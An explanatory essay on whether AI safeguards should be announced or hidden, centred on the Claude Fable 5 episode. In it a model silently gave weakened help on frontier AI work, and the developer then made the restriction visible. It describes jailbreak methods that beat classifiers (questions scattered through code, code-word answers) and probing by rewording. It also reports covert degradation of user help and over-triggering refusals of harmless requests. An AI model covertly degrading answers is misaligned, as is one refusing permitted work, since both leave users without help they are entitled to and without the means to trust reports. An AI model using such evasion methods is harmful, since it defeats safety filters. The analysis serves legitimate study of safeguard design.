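# Announced and hidden safeguards in deployed AI systems

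## Which parts of a safeguard can be announced or hidden

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a deployed AI system will do for a user. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use safeguards to stop their systems from helping with weapons, cyberattacks or child abuse, and in some cases to stop rivals from copying the system. Some safeguards are trained into the model, others are filters that run on every request, and the bluntest is an account ban. For each safeguard, the company can publish the rule and enforce it openly, publish the rule but enforce it without telling the user, or disclose neither the rule nor its enforcement.

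### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat app, the model first receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the chat window does not display. One of its uses is to fix problems quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, reports that tests found some worse answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that the company largely dealt with them by updating its app's system prompt. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) Developers can also change the instructions during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that if the company detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, it can automatically add text to the system prompt to steer the answer.

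The next part is the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two refusal boundaries in one model. The standard boundary excludes biological, chemical and cybersecurity content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI can switch on a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, which in cybersecurity also excludes most "dual-use" help, meaning help useful to both defenders and attackers. Astra can therefore treat the same request differently depending on which account sends it.

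Training alone does not stop everyone, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests that get past a safeguard. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are models that score requests or answers and flag those that seem to fall under a rule. Anthropic's earlier design used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how attackers beat this design by scattering a forbidden question through a long stretch of computer code, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that scored the answer without the question. To counter this, the team scored the answer together with the question, batch by batch, as the model wrote it.

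Running the better classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so the team put a lighter one in front of it. The lighter classifier screens everything and passes on only the suspicious part, about a tenth of traffic in one version. Because a flag at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first classifier can be set to flag more readily. In the final version, the first stage is a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it works. OpenAI uses a related method in Astra. If the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs.

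If a classifier flags the virus question, the developer may block it, let the model answer under added instructions, or pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Fable 5's app uses fallback and shows the user the name of the substitute model. In the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns the category of reason for the block. The software's developer has to set up any fallback.

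A request can have consequences for the user even after it has been answered. Some misuse is visible only across many messages, so Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for account-level patterns. It can warn or ban repeat offenders, and may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for them, as *Our Approach to User Safety* describes. OpenAI also escalates its response to business customers. According to its *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Banned users can appeal, but most appeals fail. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports about 52,000 appeals and about 1,700 overturned bans in the second half of 2025.

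### False positives and misses

A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or fail to flag a forbidden one (a miss). Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are forbidden, and a classifier flags 90 of those along with 500 harmless ones. It has missed 10 forbidden requests and wrongly flagged only about half a percent of the harmless ones. Yet about 85% of the 590 requests it flagged were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. This helps explain why Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's public list of forbidden uses, says that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* gives much the same caution about the company's own notices.

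A developer can trade missed jailbreaks against false positives by moving the score at which the classifier fires. For the forerunner of the system above, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The resulting system refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or two to three conversations in 5,000. Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate, since some of the refused or flagged requests may really have been for something forbidden.

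A developer that worries more about missing harmful requests than about complaints will make its safeguard cover more requests, even if some are benign. Anthropic deliberately had Fable 5's biology safeguards cover a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, and defended this choice in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### Five things to disclose or withhold

"Being transparent about safeguards" can mean several things, and arguments about secrecy go wrong when people run them together. A developer can separately disclose or withhold:

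- the existence of the safeguard;
- the rule it enforces;
- its construction;
- the fact that it has just acted;
- its results in tests.

The existence of a safeguard is the least risky part to disclose. For example, Anthropic tells the public that it has more sensitive filters for repeat offenders, without saying how many violations trigger them.

A developer can publish a rule at one level of detail and withhold it at another. Anthropic's public Usage Policy forbids users to design or produce biological weapons. Its classifiers work from a more detailed set of rules, called a constitution, that separates allowed content from forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a constitution on chemical weapons in an appendix. When Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Fable 5, its announcement gave examples of what was allowed (interpreting lab results) and forbidden (virology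 and toxicology) but did not include the constitution itself.

Cunningham and colleagues disclosed a lot about how their classifiers were built, including the architecture and the types of attack that had defeated the previous ones. OpenAI outlined Astra's layers in what it called a public summary of an internal report, and withheld further details in part because attackers could use them. This is redaction, which means leaving details out of a published document while stating that something has been left out. Because readers know that something is missing, they can at least ask what it is.

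A notice that a safeguard has acted can contain very little detail. The user may learn only that a check is running or that some content cannot be shown, not which words caused it. But even a brief notice gives the user something to cite in a complaint. OpenAI asks people who think a block was mistaken to send in the exact safety message they received.

Finally, a developer can publish test results while keeping a safeguard's design hidden. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to the most severe biology prompts, against 0.943 for its predecessor, and that it had become slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones. Readers can learn this without knowing how the training worked, but they need more detail to judge how far to trust such figures. Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's model showed about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query with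 a new classifier that scores question and answer together as it did with the old pair of classifiers. They also published the raw numbers, which were 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries before the change and 2 in 226,000 after, so the new rate rests on only two cases, too few for a firm estimate. They disclosed too that no participant in the bounty programme for their two-stage system found a single jailbreak that worked on all the test questions, but that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer could truthfully publish only the bounty result and leave readers unaware that other testers had succeeded.

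### Who is told

A developer can disclose each of the five parts to some people and not others. The obvious audience for a notice is the affected user, and the obvious audience for a rule is the general public. A developer can also show material it will not publish to a vetted outside person or body. OpenAI, for example, wrote three detailed scenarios of biological attack to test its safeguards against. It kept them from the public because the descriptions could themselves be dangerous, but showed them to selected third parties for comment.

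"The user" can mean either the company that sends requests through the API or the person using that company's software. The error or fallback notice goes to the company, and the person learns of it only if the company passes it on. An AI developer can therefore honestly describe a safeguard as visible even when many of the people it affects never see a notice.

### Announced is not the same as visible

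A safeguard is announced if the developer has publicly stated that it exists and what its general rule is. It is visible if the affected user gets a notice each time it acts, and hidden if not. A hidden safeguard may still be announced, but if it isn't, it is also undisclosed.

People tend to overlook the middle case, and the best-known example is Fable 5. Anthropic announced in the original system card that it would weaken the model's help with building frontier AI models, and that these measures "will not be visible to the user". Within two days it had replaced them with a visible fallback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), who quotes the system card passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic had come close ten months earlier, though, when it discussed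 adding instructions to the system prompt and did not mention notifying the user.

| Kind of safeguard | Has the developer stated it in public? | Does the user get a notice when it acts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and visible | Yes | Yes | Fable 5's fallback for cybersecurity requests in the app |
| Announced but hidden | Yes | No | Fable 5's original limits on help with frontier AI development |
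| Undisclosed | No | No | Hypothetical: a filter that weakens answers on a topic the developer has never mentioned |

The last example has to be hypothetical, since a safeguard that appears in a developer's documents is no longer undisclosed. A visible safeguard can go unannounced, but probably not for long, because the first user to get the notice can post it online.

Real systems do not always fit in one row. With its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and said so in *Cyber Safety*, a page of its public documentation. At that point, only the newest test version of one program showed users a message when their requests were rerouted; the others were due to follow within days. Until then, the safeguard was publicly announced, but only some users were told when it affected them. API customers who suspected rerouting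 could check their request logs to see which model had answered, though this was much weaker notice than a message.

The argument for hiding safeguards is that published details and visible refusals help attackers, especially those who probe the system by sending many requests to learn which ones it flags. They also help rivals who want to distill the model, which means training another model on its outputs. The argument against hiding safeguards is that users who get no notice cannot know whether they received the system's best answer, and that researchers and other outsiders cannot check a restriction they cannot see. Critics of Fable 5 raised that concern immediately, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

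## The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic had withheld an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 would have had the same hacking abilities without its safeguards, as Understanding AI pointed out, so Anthropic had good reason to make those safeguards strict.

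When a classifier in the app flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the new safeguards passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. When a request seemed to serve the development of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, Fable 5 still answered, but with deliberately weakened help, and the user got no notice.

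### The announcement

Anthropic described the visible safeguards in its launch post and the hidden one in its system card. The launch post, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, explained the fallback to Opus 4.8 and promised to inform users whenever it happened. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The launch post did not mention the safeguard on frontier AI development, as the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* noted. It appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Someone who read only the launch post would have concluded that all of Fable 5's new restrictions were visible.

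Anthropic said in the card that it added the restriction because it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had first described this concern in a risk report in February, and said it was still unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but a safeguard that acts on the request itself can also reach customers who are willing to break those terms.

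Anthropic gave three examples of the work it meant: building pretraining pipelines (the systems behind a model's first and largest round of training), building infrastructure to spread training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. It would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adjusting a small part of its weights (the numbers set during training). Anthropic gave no reason in the passage for hiding any of this from the user.

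It did contain an estimate of the safeguard's reach, which Willison reproduces: about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard could still have affected a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent about as much traffic as the average customer, it would have acted on roughly 30% of their requests, though the share would have been lower if they were heavier users, as AI companies may well be. The estimate covered every request on which the safeguard would act, without showing how many came from people who were not building a frontier model.

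Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its own researchers, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Anthropic justified the safeguard by the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development. That justification is a little awkward beside these judgments but doesn't contradict them, since a model can be useful to a rival's engineers long before it can replace them. Still, Anthropic did not know the size of the risk it was guarding against, and it did not tell the few customers disadvantaged by the precaution when they were affected.

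Several news reports misdescribed the safeguard. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said researchers had discovered that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original safeguard involved no second model, and the critics learned of it from the system card. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* described it as a measure against distillation, but the distillation safeguard was one of the visible ones. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* identified the right safeguard but wrote that Anthropic changed prompts to generate "faulty results". Anthropic had announced weaker help and listed prompt changes as one possible method, but it had not announced that Fable 5 would insert mistakes.

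A planted bug is a much bigger problem for a programmer than a mediocre suggestion. Anthropic did not explain how a weakened answer would differ from a good one, so people understandably feared planted bugs. One Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo thought Anthropic would be taking customers' money and poisoning their code.

### The critics

The software developer Jonathon Ready was one of the first people to draw attention to the passage, and Willison took the title of his post from Ready's post of 9 June. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained his own models for it, including one that reorders search results. He wrote that models that had been frontier research five years earlier were now something he adapted for a bootstrapped start-up. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but had not clearly defined it, so he could not tell whether his next project would count. Judging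 by the examples, a travel app almost certainly would not, and a visible safeguard would have let him confirm that by trying.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models (models whose weights anyone can download), published the most detailed criticism in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model and called the visible filters frustrating but intellectually consistent. He objected to the hidden safeguard, writing that an AI model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He also worried that a model could go further and silently manipulate a workplace because it classifies the work there as unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

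"Misaligned" is a contestable word for this, because AI researchers often use it for a system that pursues something its developer did not intend, and Fable 5 was doing what its developer intended. Lambert's complaint does not depend on the word. He objects that the system was acting against the person using it, who had no way to know.

Lambert also suspected Anthropic's motives. He asked why the company couldn't flag AI research requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, as it could with biology requests. Only the safeguard that held back other AI researchers worked differently, so he concluded that Anthropic was entrenching its market position in the name of safety. I find this inference weaker than his point about honesty.

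 A safeguard against distillation protects Anthropic's commercial position at least as directly, and the company made that one visible.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worried about the damage to the cause of AI safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his view that a policy of "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic needs legislators and other developers to believe it when it calls a restriction a safety measure. Even if its motives were good, they will find that harder after a restriction that also hampered its competitors and that came, as Goldman notes, just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

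Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes a similar reaction from Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who said it felt like Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

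Howard's argument is a good reply to Anthropic's worry about the overall pace of AI development, since it is odd for a company to try to limit that pace while accelerating its own work. It is a weaker reply to the worry about developers with poorer safeguards. If Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back, a wider gap between them could make the world safer, though outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's own judgement of how careful it is.

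Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, was thinking of the sciences that now depend on AI. He joked about a model that will not help with cancer and becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. In his view, concentrating these capabilities slows science down and does humanity more harm than good. His joke mixes the visible biology safeguards with the hidden one on AI development. The hidden safeguard was not announced as targeting medical researchers who train specialised models, but a classifier could have flagged one by mistake, and the researcher would never have found out.

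Telling users about the safeguard would largely answer Ready's criticism and Lambert's complaint about honesty. It would not address Howard and Neyshabur's objection to Anthropic deciding which AI research its customers could do.

### The reversal

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic backed down late on the evening of Wednesday 10 June. It told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The next day it posted a fuller explanation on its account for developers. Willison (2026) reproduces that explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

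Anthropic said in this explanation that it hid the safeguard because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Visible safeguards take time to get right because people can probe them. Each notice shows that the classifier flagged a particular wording, so a determined user can keep rewording the request until the notices stop. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch many similar wordings, and it will also catch harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives the user no such signal, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

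Hiding a safeguard may not protect it this well, but the explanation does offer an answer to Lambert's question about the missing classifier. Anthropic had been running classifiers for some time and had extended that work for Fable 5. If it had less experience with AI research requests, it may have had no classifier for them that it trusted to withstand probing by launch day. Lambert did not think this excused anything. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he advises a company that cannot meet its safety targets not to release the model.

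The new safeguard worked like the ones for cybersecurity and biology, with a visible fallback in the apps and a refusal with a stated reason in the API. Developers would soon be able to have Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, instead of programming the fallback themselves.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that this change might give some users more false positives than the hidden version had while the company refined its classifiers. The visible safeguards were already flagging too much. On the Wednesday after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

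In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since a coding test can include security work. Ordinary users encountered fallbacks far less often, but programmers with harmless tasks still had reason to expect interruptions.

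Lambert thought the trade was worthwhile because he could now try Fable 5 in his own work and know whether Anthropic was restricting him. He wrote that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than a restriction on access would have. He credited the company with moving quickly but did not think the change repaired the damage. He also wanted a programme that gave academics and non-profit researchers access without the restrictions, once Anthropic had checked who they were. Willison welcomed the change too, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

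### A partial defence

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card at length, defended much of what Anthropic was trying to do. He thought the company had every right to stop customers from using its models to build competing ones, even if its reasons were partly commercial. He also accepted the argument about probing. He wrote that, judged purely by the answers people received, the hidden safeguard was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements. He thought people who complained about Fable 5's restrictions should have compared it with the practical alternative of using Opus 4.8 for everything, because Anthropic was never going to offer them an unrestricted Mythos 5.

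Mowshowitz nevertheless called the hidden safeguard a serious mistake, because the suspicion it caused would spread far beyond the requests it touched. In his example, the safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests, but users worry about it on 3% of requests, and the worry reaches 10% or even half of all organisations. He thought this much worse than a visible safeguard that acts on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many, since the users it affects know what has happened and still get an answer from a good model. The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate, but the other figures are only illustrations, so we can't use them to determine how large the harm was. Anthropic's estimate, however, counted only the requests the safeguard would weaken and left out those it would make people doubt.

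Mowshowitz also argued that the critics drew too sharp a line, because every AI company holds its models back in ways that users cannot see, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. This is a fair point, since users usually get no notice that a model has been trained to be vague about something. But such training mostly affects everyone who raises the subject, so users can compare responses and work out what the model avoids. Fable 5's safeguard instead depended on a classifier's guess about what the request was for, so two programmers with similar questions could have received help of different quality without either knowing.

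He gave Anthropic top marks for reversing the policy within 48 hours without first trying to defend it in public. He was less impressed by the explanation and wanted the company to take more responsibility for the error and say how it happened.

### The revised system card

Anthropic published a revised card on 11 June. Its reason for the restriction remained the same, but it rewrote the description of the safeguard.

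| | Original card, 9 June | Revised card, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in the app | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Flagged request in the API | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Anthropic blocks it by default; developers can set up fallback |
| Notice | None | A message in the app, a reason in the API |
| Stated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figures; most AI development and research "should not" be affected |

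Anthropic understandably removed the figures, since they described a safeguard that no longer existed, but it did not replace them in that passage. It admitted there that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and said it would work on precision afterwards. On 9 June Anthropic had saved time by not informing users, and two days later it was saving time by accepting more false positives instead.

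Anthropic recorded in the changelog at the front of the card that it had replaced an initial version of the safeguard, and listed the sections it had changed. It did not mention there that the initial version had acted without telling users, and it did not reprint the old passage. Readers of the revised card can learn that the safeguard changed, but they need Willison's or Lambert's quotations to see why people were angry. The model welfare section kept some of the history, including a note that the first version had modified Claude's capabilities while it was running.

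Anthropic also edited its analysis of the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. It counted the safeguard as one factor reducing this risk, because rivals would have less incentive to use Fable 5 for important AI research. This reasoning was awkward when the safeguard was hidden, because a rival that used the model anyway would have received worse research help without knowing it. That is close to the harm Anthropic was assessing, except that Anthropic would have caused it on purpose. In the revision, the company deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running under the old safeguard, saying the footnote was no longer relevant.

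Users had little time to try the new arrangement. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in the software company Bike4Mind's documentation. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

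## What an attacker gains from a published rule or design

Anthropic hid Fable 5's safeguard on AI development because it expected users to probe a visible one. Developers also worry that attackers will read published rules and designs and plan around them. Security specialists have argued about this since the nineteenth century, and most now favour publication, but their reasons apply only partly to AI safeguards. An attacker learns little from a general rule, more from a description of the design, and a great deal from a copy of the classifier that they can run on their own computer.

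### Kerckhoffs's principle

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that an army should be able to lose its cipher system to the enemy without coming to harm. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later wrote, "The enemy knows the system being used". In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "open design" among their principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, designers should assume that attackers know how the system works, and should rely only on keeping a key secret.

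In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a legal scholar and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, explains keys with a toy cipher that turns letters into numbers by counting up from a starting point. Everyone knows the method, and the starting point is the key. An attacker can try all 26 starting points, but real keys are long random numbers, and no computer can try them all. If someone steals one user's key, that user can switch to a new one, and the thief still can't read anyone else's messages.

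Hall and her colleagues would criticize a system that depends on attackers not knowing its design as "security by obscurity". They accept that hiding a well-built design makes an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out the design. A contributor to CERIAS, Purdue University's centre for information security, makes the same point and accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan that obscurity gives no security at all. The objection is to relying on secrecy, because a company that does so may feel safer than it is, and outsiders can't find and report the flaws in a design they have never seen.

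An AI classifier has no part that works like a cryptographic key. The developer trains it on examples, from which it learns a boundary between what it flags and what it lets through. Attackers want to know where that boundary is wrong, and the developer does not fully know this either. Moving the boundary takes new training and tests, and the new classifier may well make some of the same mistakes because it has to block the same things. A cryptographer can count the keys an attacker would have to try, but a developer can only estimate a classifier's strength by having people attack it.

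Developers of AI systems therefore have a better justification for withholding details than cryptographers do. Relying on that secrecy is also riskier for them, because they can't recover from a leak by issuing a new key.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Swire returned to the subject in a 2004 article. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for people who study software flaws, he wrote that one way to frame the article was to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. He thought soldiers, who keep their defences secret, and programmers, who publish theirs, could both be right about their own problems.

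According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

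Disclosure makes sense in the open-source case, and secrecy makes sense in the military case. In the information-sharing case, the defender has to weigh two large effects against each other and may want to tell only some people.

Swire's earlier draft is more useful for deciding which case applies. He imagines a householder who digs a pit across a path and covers it with leaves. The pit catches the first trespasser but works badly after that, especially if he can warn his friends. The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they can pass on what they learn. When attackers can do all three, the defender needs something like a high wall, which works even if everyone can see it.

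A public chatbot is a bad place for a hidden safeguard, because attackers will eventually discover much of what the developer doesn't publish. An attempt takes almost no money or effort, and people all over the world can make attempts at the same time. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's older classifiers, a million queries from equally skilled testers would turn up about 19 serious vulnerabilities. Attackers can learn from their attempts, particularly from visible refusals, and can post a working jailbreak online within minutes. Account bans make attempts harder, but only for people who can't easily open another account.

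Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera doesn't notice it and can't warn his friends, so the camera stays useful through many attacks. Anthropic's search for suspicious patterns across an account is similar, since a user who triggers it may see no immediate sign. This supports Anthropic's decision not to publish how many violations make someone a repeat offender.

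Secrecy also works better against unskilled attackers. The security experts Swire interviewed said that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. He also describes attackers who follow someone else's instructions and are stuck if one step fails. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot are probably similar, able to copy a published jailbreak but not to invent another when the developer blocks it.

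Defenders can recover some of the advantage they have against a first attack by changing their defences often, preferably at random. Swire suggests that software companies could ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one copy would fail on others. An AI developer could similarly rotate between several classifiers, but it would have to train and test each one, and running several at once would also add computing costs. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, a single pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

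Swire also asks what defenders gain from disclosure. He thinks it helps them most when many separate people have to install the defence and nobody can reach them all privately or order them to act. With most chatbots, though, the developer runs the system and can fix a flaw in the safeguard for everyone at once without telling the public. Publication mainly benefits other developers, who can copy a good defence, and outside researchers, who may find the next flaw.

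Adam Shostack, a security specialist, admired Swire's model but doubted that anyone could use it with confidence. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), he argues that defenders find it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attack, and make bad decisions if they underestimate it. Swire agreed in a reply that the estimate was often hard. An AI developer relies on the same kind of estimate when it withholds a detail because it thinks attackers would need months to discover it.

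Some information clearly helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, found that full disclosure of a flaw made attacks spread faster and reach more of their targets than limited disclosure did. But the study concerned specific flaws, and a company can publish how its safeguard works without publishing a flaw it hasn't fixed. Security researchers commonly tell the company about a flaw first and the public later, once there has been time to fix it.

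### A model of people who adapt to a known rule

The arguments so far treat everyone who studies a rule as an attacker, but honest people study rules too, and a developer that hides its rule from attackers also hides it from honest people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a formal model of this. The paper begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents would soon buy books that nobody read.

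The model applies equally well to a bank that decides who gets a loan. It uses these symbols:

- *x* is an applicant's true features, such as a credit score.
- *h*(*x*) is the correct decision, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal.
- *f*(*x*) is the decision under the bank's rule.
- *c*(*x*, *u*) is what it costs the applicant to change features *x* into features *u*.

The bank first commits to a rule *f*. Each applicant, whose original features are *x*, then presents the features *u* that maximize *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*), where *c*(*x*, *u*) is the cost of changing *x* to *u*. Approval is worth +1 to the applicant and refusal −1, so changing a refusal into an approval is worthwhile if *c*(*x*, *u*) is less than 2. The bank wants its decision on *u* to match the correct decision on *x*. The model assumes that applicants know the rule and respond perfectly, that the bank knows *c*, and that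 the changes don't make anyone more creditworthy.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 500 with scores above 0 deserve a loan. Applicants will raise their scores to get a loan, but only by less than 2 points, because a larger increase isn't worth the cost. If the bank announces that it will approve everyone who scores at least 0, the 477 applicants between −2 and 0 will raise their scores to 0 and get loans they don't deserve. But the bank can anticipate this and announce a threshold of 2. Then everyone above 0 will reach the threshold and nobody below 0 will, so the bank gets every decision right even though its rule is public.

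The higher threshold forces deserving applicants between 0 and 2 to spend effort on looking better than they are. Still, the example shows how a well-designed rule can work even after it is published. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn near-optimal rules when the effort needed to game them has a fairly simple form, but proved that without this restriction even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers' estimates of the effort involved were substantially wrong.

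### What happens when the bank hides the rule

Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, though they allowed that some problems might require it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines a bank that sets its threshold in anticipation of gaming but keeps it secret. Applicants guess the rule from decisions they have seen others receive, and adapt to their guess.

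If the threshold in the example is still 2 and applicants think it is 1.9, most deserving applicants will raise their scores to 1.9 and stop, so the bank will refuse them. Only the 23 people whose true scores are 2 or more will get a loan, and 477 deserving people will not. If applicants guess 2.1, they will overshoot and mostly succeed, but 40 deserving people will think the threshold is out of reach and not try.

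| Bank's threshold | What applicants believe | Deserving people refused | Undeserving people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, published | 0 | 0 | 477 |
| 2, published | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, hidden | 1.9 | 477 | 0 |
| 2, hidden | 2.1 | 40 | 0 |

The applicants who guessed 1.9 were nearly right. Only about 6 people in 1,000 have true scores between 1.9 and 2, where the guessed rule and the real one disagree. But hundreds of people move their scores into that gap because they are aiming for the guessed threshold, so the small error in the guess leads to many wrong decisions.

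Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. If err(*f*, *g*) is the share of wrong decisions when the bank uses rule *f* and applicants believe it uses rule *g*, the price of opacity is err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*). It is 0.477 in the third row of the table and 0.040 in the fourth.

They also proved that hiding the rule makes the bank less accurate if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many applicants as the published rule gets wrong. Let *E* be the share of applicants whose outcome changes. In this model, all of them go from approval to refusal. Refusing those who did not deserve approval corrects a mistake. Their share can't exceed err(*f*, *f*), the published rule's error rate, because that rule wrongly approved all of them. The other refusals are new mistakes. The price of opacity is the share of new mistakes minus the share of corrected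 ones, so it is at least *E* − 2 × err(*f*, *f*).

In a simulation with the same bell curve and costs as the example, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by around 30 points once they had seen about 100. The researchers then used 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had little information, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096 decisions. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the deserving applicants whom a published rule would have approved. The researchers simulated the applicants' responses rather than observing real ones, and used Prosper's own risk ratings as the correct answers.

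People with fewer contacts did worse because they had fewer decisions to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes later work on how unequal access to such examples makes decisions unfair between groups.

Secrecy can help the bank in this model. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the price of opacity was negative, because people's wrong guesses happened to cancel out the bank's own errors. A bank that could predict the guesses could also allow for them. And if the rule were so secret that nobody tried to adapt, the bank in the example could set its threshold at 0 and get every decision right. Secrecy becomes a problem when a bank expects people to adapt, hides the rule anyway, and doesn't know what they will guess.

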